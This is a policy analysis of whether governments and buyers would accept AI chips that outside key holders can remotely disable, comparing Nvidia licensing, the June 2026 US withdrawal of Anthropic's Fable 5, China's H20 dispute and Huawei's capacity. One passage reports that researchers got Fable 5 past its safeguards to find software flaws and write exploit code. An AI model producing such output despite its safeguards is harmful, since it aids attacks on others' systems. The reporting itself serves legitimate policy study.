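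In release 16 of Nvidia's virtual GPU software, a licence lease lasts one day by default, and customers can set it to anything from 10 minutes to 7 days, according to the *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. A machine that never gets a licence works normally for 20 minutes and then slows down. After 24 hours, it can no longer run programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs.

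The current rules for AI work, in Nvidia's *Licensing*, are more lenient towards customers who have had a licence. A machine that starts without one still has only 20 minutes before its computing speed falls to an idle level. But a machine that loses contact with the licence server keeps working at full speed for 7 days by default before it slows in the same way. In both cases, the speed recovers as soon as a licence arrives.

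Some companies therefore already accept accelerators that become useless when permission runs out. The terms are much kinder than Buterin's.

| | Nvidia virtual GPU licence | Buterin's weekly approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | The supplier | Any of three international bodies |
| What happens if the connection fails? | 7 days at full speed by default | The chip runs until the current approval ends |
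| What happens at expiry? | Speed falls to an idle level | Full stop |
| Can the customer run the server that grants permission? | Yes | No |
| Can the customer avoid the requirement? | Usually, by running AI directly on the whole GPU | Only by using hardware outside the scheme |

Even so, ordinary mistakes can leave customers without a licence. In release 19, a request fails if the clocks on the two machines differ by more than 10 minutes, and Nvidia gives a missed change to or from summer time as a common cause. Nvidia's *Licensing Issues* warns that newer versions of the software can't get licences from older licence servers. It also advises customers not to take out a lease on the last day of their subscription. Petrie's designs would avoid the problem of mismatched clocks, because they count clock cycles or operations instead of hours. But a scheme with three key holders could run into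 incompatible versions whenever any one of them updated its systems.

Paying a supplier is also different from needing an outside body's consent. Nvidia wants customers to use its software and pay for it, so a customer can normally end a dispute by paying, and Nvidia would lose business if its licence servers kept failing. A key holder exists partly to stop chips. It may refuse a customer who has done nothing wrong, payment will not change its decision, and it loses no sales if its servers are unreliable. The long life of Nvidia's software suggests that companies can accept regular approvals when they trust the motives of whoever grants them, but it gives little reason to think they would trust a body whose job is to refuse approval in a crisis.

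### Sites cut off from the internet

Some organisations keep their servers off the internet to protect secrets or dangerous machinery. Haslam (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, reports that such servers have become vital to some big AI users. Nvidia already offers licences that work offline. A customer can run a licence server inside its own data centre with no link to Nvidia, using a file that stays valid for three years. Nvidia allows up to nine of these licence servers to back each other up. A single offline machine can also read its licence from a file on its own disk.

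Employees could also carry approvals into an offline site by hand. The signatures in Buterin's proposal are the same for every machine, so an employee could copy them from a public website and bring them in on a memory stick once a week. The files in Petrie's firmware design also travel only into the site, which could store several at once.

Petrie's embedded off-switch is harder to use offline because of the random numbers that each chip sends out. At 10 kilobytes per chip and one approval a day, a site with 1,000 chips would send out only 10 megabytes a day. But random numbers look the same as encrypted data, so a security officer who inspected the files couldn't tell whether somebody had hidden stolen secrets in them. A defence contractor might refuse the chips for that reason alone.

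The harder disagreement is over how far in advance a site can receive its approvals. The operator of an offline site would want them years ahead, as Nvidia's three-year file provides. But a site with three years of approvals could keep running through a pause of one to two years. If the key holders limited the site to a week's supply, a delivery delayed by a snowstorm or a sick courier could stop its chips.

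## Would governments build on chips that outsiders can stop?

A government that builds its own AI computing centre usually wants to avoid depending on anyone else. Chips that can be disabled remotely would restore that dependence, because a tax office or defence ministry could lose its computers whenever a foreign key holder declined to sign an approval. US allies saw an example of this kind of dependence in June 2026, when a US government order stopped two AI models. The order stopped no chips, but European politicians immediately called it a kill switch.

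### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of organisations that protect computer systems. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later found that much weaker models could do the same.

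On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

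European users, including NATO, lost access without notice, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government asked for an exemption, and the White House told it there was "zero chance".

On 26 June, the US government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, about 19 days after the order. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing capacity for joint research. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

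If a key holder had stopped a national computing centre's chips for the same 19 days, the centre would have missed two or three weekly approvals. At Nscale's average price, the lost revenue would have been about $700 million per gigawatt.

### Alarm in Europe and Canada

Europeans had worried about something like this for years. *Get over your X*, from the European think tank ECFR, imagines a US president declaring a digital emergency in November 2026 and restricting cloud and AI services abroad. CSIS's *The Transatlantic Tech Clash* raises the possibility of Washington asking cloud providers to cut off Denmark in a confrontation over Greenland.

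French politicians who agree on little else reacted similarly. Jordan Bardella on the right urged support for the French AI developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.," according to the law professor Théodore Christakis in *The Anthropic episode*. The French AI and Digital Council wrote in *Dependence Day?* that the kill switch had materialised. Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined the calls for European AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that Canadian leaders were also alarmed. A former US official called it "absurd" that American policy allowed exports of advanced AI chips to China while stopping Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States.

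Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington in late June to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains. His main request was guaranteed access to advanced US chips and AI models, and he left without even an informal assurance, according to Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to models, but by October US controls had only tightened. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, dismissed Europe's wish for technological sovereignty as backward. The EU and Canada were meanwhile looking for ways to bargain together.

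Viola was asking about future supplies. A buyer of chips that can be disabled remotely would also need a guarantee that the seller's government would keep approving the chips it had already bought. A government that won't promise future sales seems unlikely to give that guarantee.

### Was the order aimed at allies?

Christakis criticised the order but argues that it was not a weapon against Europe. According to the press reports he relies on, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. When they decided to compel the company, export control was the only law they could use immediately, and it covers foreigners. Emergency economic powers would have required the president to declare an emergency over a largely foreign threat. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than withdraw them.

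Reiners also considers the fears overblown and calls the order a kneejerk response to a security problem. He points out that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving customers. A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

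Christakis and Reiners's account would not reassure someone buying chips, even though they make a good case about the motive. A hasty stop harms the owner as much as a hostile one, and some of the officials involved reportedly came to think the document that caused the alarm was misleading. Christakis accepts that one government withdrew a leading technology worldwide at short notice.

His strongest evidence, that Americans lost the models too, also depends on Anthropic's inability to tell foreigners from Americans. Under either of Petrie's chip designs, a key holder can refuse approval to a single owner, so officials could have stopped chips in Europe and left those in Texas running.

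In June, users could also switch to an older Anthropic model or a competitor's, or run a freely downloadable model on their own accelerators. If the accelerators stop, every model on them stops too, including Mistral's. Ordinary chips within its borders are therefore a country's main protection against a repeat of June, and a lock controlled from abroad would remove that protection.

Buterin's scheme would at least give more warning than the 90 minutes officials reportedly gave Anthropic to act. Chips with weekly approvals would run until the current approval ended, so if a decision to stop them came at a random moment, allies would have three and a half days on average to object.

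### What governments said and what they bought

European governments have acted more cautiously than they have spoken. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June, while Fable was still unavailable, that the EU had joined the US-led alliance. France had dropped its objections after Washington gave informal assurances that the EU wouldn't have to copy US export controls on chips.

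The EU is also due to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with the United States, Euronews (2026) reported on 1 June. The agreement shows what Europe intended to buy before the shock of the order. Europe has few alternatives. According to Besch and Varma's *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, American companies control 70% of its cloud market. Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations* notes that no European company can make AI chips comparable to Nvidia's.

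The EU's plans to buy more European technology also came before the order. In October 2025, the Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework to use in a €180 million tender for its own cloud services. It grades bidders from 0 to 4 on questions such as who controls the company, whose laws apply to it and where its hardware comes from. The top grade requires complete EU control, with no critical dependencies outside the EU.

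On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order, the Commission published a wider Tech Sovereignty Package. According to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), it includes a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. The European Parliament and national governments must agree to these proposals before they become law. The proposals are less ambitious than the speeches. The Next Web (2026) reported that the new Chips Act relies on incentives for buyers and drops an earlier goal of a 20% share of the world chip market. In a text quoted by WITA, a Washington trade association, the Commission wrote that technological sovereignty "does not equate isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling".

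A remotely disableable chip with a key holder outside the EU would presumably fail the top grade for sovereignty. An ordinary Nvidia GPU might fail as well, because Europe can't replace it. But a customer with an ordinary GPU depends on a foreign country mainly at the time of purchase, while a disableable chip needs foreign signatures for its whole working life. A purchasing rule that treated the two alike would ignore the risk that the disableable chip might stop during a diplomatic crisis, when an ordinary one would keep running. For the same reason, Europe's willingness to buy $40 billion of ordinary chips is weak evidence that it would buy disableable ones.

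Governments have also guarded their autonomy in much smaller matters. In November, Washington wanted to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions and to risks to their freedom to regulate. If they object to these terms, they would object much more strongly to letting outsiders stop their computers. But they did join the original alliance, and a similar need for chips could lead them to accept conditions they dislike.

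### The Pentagon's objection to its own supplier

The US government has raised a similar objection to an American company. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons, according to European Business Magazine's *‘The AI War Has Already Begun’*. It had also asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and in March 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", as Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) noted.

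On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation under another law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

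Anthropic is subject to American law, and the Pentagon can buy from its competitors. Buterin's key holders, by contrast, would be international bodies, at least one without military ties, and no competitor could supply a missing signature. A defence ministry that won't tolerate a domestic supplier's influence over its software is very unlikely to let foreign bodies stop its hardware. If Washington held the only key to chips sold abroad, it would be asking allied armed forces to accept a risk much like the one it refuses to take with Anthropic.

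The comparison is imperfect because a company that controls a model can change how it behaves, perhaps without the customer noticing, while an approval only determines whether a chip runs. US courts also tend to defer to the government on national security, so the ruling is better evidence of what the Pentagon may refuse than of how large the risk is.

A common signature might make the idea less alarming to generals, because an enemy's covered chips would stop too, but only if they believed the enemy had no uncovered chips. Armed forces would probably demand an exemption instead. Suppose their exempt chips made up 5% of the world's AI computing power, and other machines outside the scheme made up another 5%. In a pause, armed forces would control half of the AI computing power still running. Civilian buyers could hardly see such a pause as applying equally to everyone, and governments would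 have a reason to move civilian work into military data centres.

### Who should hold the keys?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this question in more detail than Buterin does. It describes a second processor that sits beside the accelerator in a tamper-proof case. The processor would enforce agreed rules and accept changes to them only if signed by major states or groups of states.

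The table compares four ways of sharing out the keys.

| Who holds the keys? | Who can stop a buyer's chips? | What could the buyer's government do? |
|---|---|---|
| One foreign government | That government | Negotiate or retaliate |
| Three international bodies, all of which must sign | Any one of the three | Try to influence all three |
| The same panel, with one key held by the buyer's government | Either of the other two, or the government itself | Threaten to stop everyone else |
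| Several states including the buyer's, any one of which can approve | Nobody, unless the buyer's government agrees | Keep its chips running, even in a pause |

If each body independently had a 2% chance in any year of deciding to withhold its signature, a single key holder would stop the chips in 2% of years, and at least one of Buterin's three would do so in 5.9%.

A seat on the panel would not solve the problem. If the buyer's government held one of the three keys, there would still be a 4% chance each year that the other two bodies would stop its chips. The government could use its key to stop other countries' chips, but not to keep its own running.

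Aarne and Petrie also consider a rule under which a signature from any one of several major states is enough to keep chips running, so chips would stop only if all of those states agreed. This would protect a state with a key from being cut off by the others, but for the same reason, that state could ignore a pause that every other key holder wanted.

Most countries couldn't have their own key. If 30 governments all had to sign, each with the same 2% chance of refusing, the chips would stop in about 45% of years. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a key. But members of a group can disagree, as EU governments did over Pax Silica, and a deadlock would stop the chips just as a refusal would.

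Requiring every key holder to approve new rules lets each state block rules it opposes, but requiring the same unanimity to keep the chips running would let any one holder stop all the others. The rules Aarne and Petrie propose would expire, perhaps every three months, so a state could refuse to renew them until it got concessions elsewhere. They would address this by letting a majority extend the existing rules when the key holders can't agree on new ones.

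Aarne and Petrie also propose a minimum level of use that no key holder could take away, which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips whose permission had expired could still work in small clusters or run finished models that an authority had already approved as safe. That would be enough for a tax office to keep working, but not for a national laboratory training new models. They expect this guarantee to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

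### Does it help if nobody can single out one country?

Buterin's common signature makes it expensive for a large country to bully a small one. A government with 40 gigawatts of covered chips could not stop the chips of a country with one gigawatt without stopping its own as well. At Nscale's price, that would cost the large country about $10.3 billion a week and the small one $258 million.

The June episode gives this argument some support. Customers in the United States lost the models too, so they had a reason to want them back quickly. But once the government could approve users selectively, it gave American organisations access to Mythos before foreign ones. A common signature would have restored everyone's access at the same time. The order also shows that a government may accept harm to its own companies when it thinks the danger is serious enough, so a stop that affects everyone equally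 is not unlikely.

The protection is also weakest against a government that has little to lose. A key holder with few data centres could threaten to stop the whole world's chips with almost no harm to itself. So could a country that had kept plenty of ordinary chips or made its own. China's regulators questioned Nvidia in 2025 about possible hidden controls in its H20 chips, and a country with the same suspicions might build up a supply of chips that work without outside approval, purely as a precaution.

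Aarne and Petrie describe a more dangerous form of the same problem. A state might secretly find a way to bypass the lock on its own chips and then refuse to sign approvals for other countries' chips. It would then be the only country still computing at full scale, because the others had complied. They think even this possibility could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states.

International bodies would be harder to capture than a single government, but they depend on states for money, staff and offices. A government that could pressure just one of Buterin's three bodies to withhold its signature could stop every covered chip. A shutdown might also favour one side even if everyone's chips stopped together. A country under cyberattack would lose the models that help it find and repair flaws in its hospitals' and banks' systems, while an attacker who had already planted its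 software would need much less computing power.

A common signature therefore addresses one fear well, that a powerful country will switch off a weaker country's chips and keep running its own. It does much less for a government that objects to any outside veto or doubts that its rivals would stop.

### Who builds the lock?

Governments would also have to trust the people who designed and made the lock, since a hidden flaw could let someone stop the chips without a key. Aarne and Petrie point to long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They expect some states to insist on a new design that rival countries develop together, with engineers required to justify every choice.

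If rivals couldn't cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own version of the security processor, and every accelerator would contain both. The accelerator would lock if their outputs didn't match. Neither bloc could then misuse a secret flaw in its own part, and a third country could trust the chip as long as it believed that the two blocs weren't conspiring. The extra cost might rise from 5% of the chip's price to 10%. A fault in either processor could stop the chip, so buyers would get more protection against sabotage but also more accidental shutdowns.

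Aarne and Petrie also want representatives of each bloc in the factories, and detailed tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one altered device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. A saboteur who needed only a few dozen would probably escape detection, though distributing devices to customers at random would make it hard to get the altered ones into a particular country's data centre.

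None of this exists yet. Ansari found that the hardware controls most useful for an international treaty are also the least developed, and listed concerns about sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through chips. Ansari argues that because no chip can be completely tamper-proof, the realistic standard is hardware that reveals tampering, as in nuclear inspections. Under that standard, a government worried about its chips being switched off might find evidence of sabotage only after they had stopped.

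### Why a government might want a key

A government might still accept the chips because of the power they would give it over others. Aarne and Petrie discuss "sovereignty guarantees", by which they mean assurances that one state's AI development won't threaten other states' security, for example by making their nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent, rather than promises to leave a country's chips running. They admit that such assurances would be extremely hard to verify, because inspectors might eventually have to monitor a country's whole research system.

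They contrast this with "balance of power guarantees", which would stop one state from getting too far ahead. They list several ways to do this, including caps on model size and a mutual veto, which would let each bloc disable much of the others' AI computing power. The veto is meant to give states that have fallen behind a way to make the leaders slow down or share their technology. They don't expect states to use it regularly.

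A country with 1% of the world's covered computing power might benefit from holding a key, because it would gain a veto over the other 99% while exposing only its own 1% to an outside veto. The scheme is unattractive to the leading country, which would expose more computing power and gain a veto over less. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which would let them keep most of their advantage.

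A leader might agree anyway if it was frightened enough of an uncontrolled race. Aarne and Petrie model two rival blocs that can keep an agreement or break it. In a simplified version, keeping it is worth 1 to each side, winning the race is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. If the side that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning when no catastrophe occurs, and a race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, then:

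value of breaking the agreement = 0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c) = 1.125 × (1 − c)

This is less than 1 when c is above about 11%, close to the 10% that Aarne and Petrie say could be enough in their fuller model. The threshold depends heavily on how much each side values winning, rising to 33% if winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5. The model has only two players, so it can't show whether countries without a key would accept the scheme.

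Even governments that want an agreement might not want one that can stop their chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Under such an agreement, a side that caught the other cheating could immediately resume its own work, whereas if its chips were locked, it would first have to find a way to unlock them.

The United States has far more AI computing power than any other country, and its companies design most of the world's accelerators. It would therefore have the most to lose if other governments held a key, and the governments that would gain the most from holding one would need its consent.

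## Would chip makers outside the scheme take the business?

A buyer that objects to the lock can look for a chip without one. Whether it switches depends on how much it expects shutdowns to cost, how much more an unlocked chip costs, and whether anyone can supply one.

### The switching rule

Suppose a buyer expects shutdowns to take a share L of the work that a remotely disableable chip would otherwise do. The buyer gets only 1 − L of the work it paid for, so each unit costs more than the price suggests. A rival chip without the mechanism is the better purchase if:

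rival's cost per unit of work < disableable chip's cost per unit of work ÷ (1 − L)

The earlier estimates of the loss from a global pause give low values of L. If a buyer instead expects to lose its chips for good, at a constant yearly rate h during a five-year life, then L = 1 − (1 − e^(−5h)) ÷ (5h).

| What the buyer expects | L | How much more a rival chip can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% yearly chance of an 18-month global pause | 1.2% | 1.2% |
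| 10% yearly chance of the same pause | 10% | 11% |
| 10% yearly rate of permanent cut-off | 21% | 27% |
| 22.5% yearly rate of permanent cut-off | 40% | 67% |

A state that expects to be a target belongs near the bottom of the table. Everyone's chips restart after a global pause, but a stop aimed at one country could last as long as the conflict behind it. It would also probably come during a war or trade dispute, when that country most needed its computers. Buterin's common signature would lower such a state's L, because nobody could withhold the signature from that state alone.

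"Cost" here means the total cost of doing the work, including buildings, electricity and staff, because stopped chips leave the building idle too. If chips make up 60% of that total and L is 10%, the rival's chips can cost about 18% more. But the buyer must also pay to adapt its software, and if that adds 10% to the total cost, nearly all of the rival's advantage disappears.

The rule also leaves out what an uncovered chip could earn during a pause. At a 5% yearly chance of a pause, L is 5.5%, which justifies paying 5.8% more for an uncovered chip. But if rents rose tenfold while covered chips were off, an uncovered chip's expected earnings over five years would be about 60% higher than a covered one's. A buyer that expected such a rise might pay a large premium for an uncovered chip even if it thought a pause was unlikely, unless it also expected governments to order uncovered chips to stop.

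### China and the H20

The closest real case is Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia says has no off-switch. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers, with less computing power than its best products, to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale anyway in April 2025, then reversed the decision in July.

About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, according to Tang's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (2025). The regulator wanted to know whether anyone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it identified no particular flaw in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said that American AI experts had revealed that the technology for remote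 shutdown was mature. So debate in Washington about possible chip features was enough for the regulator to summon a supplier.

Under Chinese law, a summons can lead to a formal security review, though it is not itself a penalty. The US memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop its products, and Geopolitechs notes that other Chinese companies also became wary of Micron.

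Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Its August blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. The post cites the Clipper chip, a failed US government encryption scheme of the 1990s, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts optional software that the customer controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature.

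Part of this argument is about secret controls, so it doesn't apply to a lock that everyone knows about. The point about hackers still applies, but in a different form. Someone who stole the key holders' private keys could issue false approvals, which would keep chips running. To stop the chips, an attacker would have to keep genuine approvals from reaching them. Under Buterin's scheme, disabling one of the three key holders for a little over a week would stop every covered machine. This single point of failure is a real weakness, even though Nvidia also has a commercial reason to oppose switches.

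Beijing then pressured the buyers. Over several weeks, officials sent notices to Chinese companies discouraging them from using H20s, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, but it was not a ban. In some of the notices, officials asked companies whether they had found security problems in Nvidia's hardware and why they didn't buy Chinese chips instead.

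### What happened to sales

Nvidia sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter that ended four days before the summons (Nvidia, 2025). The company left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter because of "geopolitical issues", though its finance chief, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion if those issues eased (Fortune, 2025). H20 sales in the forecast quarter were about $50 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*.

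In December 2025, President Donald Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered about two million by January. China blocked the chips at customs that month and two weeks later conditionally cleared three companies to buy more than 400,000, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. In May, Washington licensed about ten companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but none of those chips had arrived. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told companies to pause their orders while it reviewed the security of its supply chain.

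Deliveries began later in the year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Kress, who had become interim chief executive the week before, announced the halt on 17 November without explaining it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

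| Quarter ending | Nvidia's sales of China-licensed chips |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | No H20s to customers based in China |
| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of H200-family chips |
| January 2027 (forecast) | None |

The $2.4 billion was about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Before the US export controls, China provided 20–25% of the company's revenue.

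### Fear of a switch, or something else?

Suspicion of a kill switch can explain at most part of these figures. The US ban came before the suspicion became public, and it explains most of the missing sales in the first half of 2025. New American export rules also appeared the day before Nvidia announced the November 2026 halt (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

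Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and did so well before the regulator raised the issue of remote shutdown. Bloomberg reported in September 2024, almost a year earlier, that officials were steering companies away from the H20. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, thought Beijing was using regulatory uncertainty to ensure that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could sell every chip it could make. Kress blamed "an increasingly competitive" Chinese market as well as geopolitics for the missing H20 orders, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call for the October 2025 quarter. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that refusing the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips, and Washington did offer the H200 a few months later.

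Under the Hong Kong arrangement, Beijing told companies to keep H200s outside the mainland, though their engineers can still use them over a network. This protects the home market for Chinese chip makers, which is the reason The Next Web gives. Fear of a remote off switch doesn't easily explain the arrangement, because an American official who could turn off an H200 in Shanghai could also turn one off in Hong Kong.

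Officials in the Biden administration estimated that without the H20, Chinese companies would pay three to six times as much to run advanced models. Under the switching rule, a buyer would refuse the H20 purely for fear of a shutdown only if it expected to lose 67–83% of the chip's value. Chinese companies kept ordering Nvidia chips by the hundred thousand, so they clearly didn't expect a loss that large.

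Fear of a shutdown switch probably did affect sensitive work. The guidance was strictest for government and security uses, where a shutdown would do the most harm, and China's Ministry of State Security had already recommended domestic chips for confidential posts. The H20 case is fairly good evidence that a rival state would keep chips that can be disabled out of its government offices. It gives little indication of how many sales a real lock would lose elsewhere.

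### The industry's warning

American technology companies have made a similar argument against the location checks in the Chip Security Act. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body whose members make chips and run clouds, wrote in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that Chinese companies would market their products as "tracking-free". He thinks friendly countries would then have to choose between faster American technology and Chinese technology they might trust more.

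The Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another trade group, also asked Congress in July 2025 to reconsider what they called "burdensome" requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Both groups represent companies that would have to build and pay for the checks. Flynn offers a forecast as evidence, rather than lost orders.

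The think tank CSIS, which has less money at stake, makes much the same case. Its paper *The Architecture of AI Leadership* suggests that controls inside American chips could help suppliers in countries such as France, Germany and Israel, who might market themselves as politically neutral. It draws a parallel with the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they worry that the US could control it through its software. Those countries also had doubts about the aircraft's cost, so the parallel is suggestive at best.

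These warnings all concern a check that can't stop a chip. If buyers dislike being tracked, they should dislike a remote shutoff more, so the industry's argument is stronger against chips that can be disabled remotely than against the bill it was written to oppose. But customers can leave only if another chip maker can supply them.

### What could Huawei supply?

Huawei will reportedly make about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. According to Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, these would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. McGuire's deliberately generous estimate from December 2025 assumed two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so it could replace only that share of Nvidia's output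 if every chip went to customers leaving Nvidia.

Manufacturing is one limit on Chinese chip makers. US and allied export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, and the country's leading manufacturer, SMIC, can't get past the 7-nanometre generation of chip technology. Nvidia's last AI chip of that generation, the A100, came out in 2020. Huawei's plans include two chips due in 2026 with less processing power than the Ascend 910C it was already selling.

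Memory is another limit. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million of the processor pieces used in its AI chips but finish only 200,000–300,000 chips, because it lacked enough memory. Chinese memory makers have since improved, so this limit may ease before the manufacturing limit does.

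McGuire and Bresnick both want strict export controls, so they have a reason to stress Huawei's weakness, just as the trade groups have a reason to stress its strength. But Chinese companies' orders support the low estimates, because the companies wouldn't have sought two million H200s if Huawei could have met their needs.

China would also have to give up chips that it wants itself. Beijing has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and that demand already uses up much of the supply. McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owns a data centre abroad with a large cluster of AI chips. He calculates that the 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips promised to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had as much processing power as half of Huawei's output that year. Beijing might still supply a few important governments, but it couldn't supply many.

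### Performance, price and software

Huawei's 910C chip also performs about 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, according to researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. If the two cost the same to buy and run, a buyer would choose the 910C only if it expected shutdowns to reduce the H100's value by more than 40%. A state that feared being cut off might well expect that, but a bank in Singapore probably wouldn't.

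Nvidia's newer chips widen the gap. On paper, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and McGuire expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. At L = 10%, Huawei would have to charge less than 22% of Nvidia's price to win a customer who cared only about processing power per dollar, and less than 7% once the gap reached seventeen times. Huawei's customers would also spend more on electricity, because they would have to power several chips to match one of Nvidia's. But processing power is only a rough guide to a chip's usefulness, because running a finished model often depends more on memory speed. That is why Chinese companies wanted the H20 despite its modest processing power.

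Software also discourages customers from switching chips. Developers have written much of their code for Nvidia's CUDA system and must rewrite or retest parts of it for other chips. A company does this work once, however many chips it buys, so the work deters a company with 100 chips far more than one with 100,000. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has trained a model on domestically made chips, so switching is possible. But in August 2025 Homin Lee, a strategist at the bank Lombard Odier, thought Chinese chips might be less versatile for some of the work China's AI companies wanted to do.

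New designers in Europe or Israel would have less trouble with performance but more trouble staying outside the scheme. CSIS puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at upwards of $500 million, less than half a percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in a single quarter. Design cost is therefore not the main obstacle. But TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips, so a newcomer would probably have to use its factories, and a rule enforced there would apply to the newcomer too.

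If there were only enough uncovered chips for a few customers, sellers could raise the price until only the buyers with the highest L still wanted them. Those buyers would include states that expected a cut-off and developers that intended to keep working through a pause. Even if the scheme lost only a few percent of the market, that share might include the customers it most needed to cover.

### Satellites without American parts

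Satellite makers faced a similar problem in 1999. After American companies had been accused of helping China improve its rockets, Congress placed commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules for exporting weapons. A European manufacturer that used even one listed American component then needed US permission to export the finished satellite, and the US wouldn't allow it to be launched from China.

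The company now called Thales Alenia Space, based in France and Italy, designed a satellite without such components and marketed it as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched several from the mid-2000s. Over roughly the same period, the American share of the world's satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to around 40%, according to industry figures.

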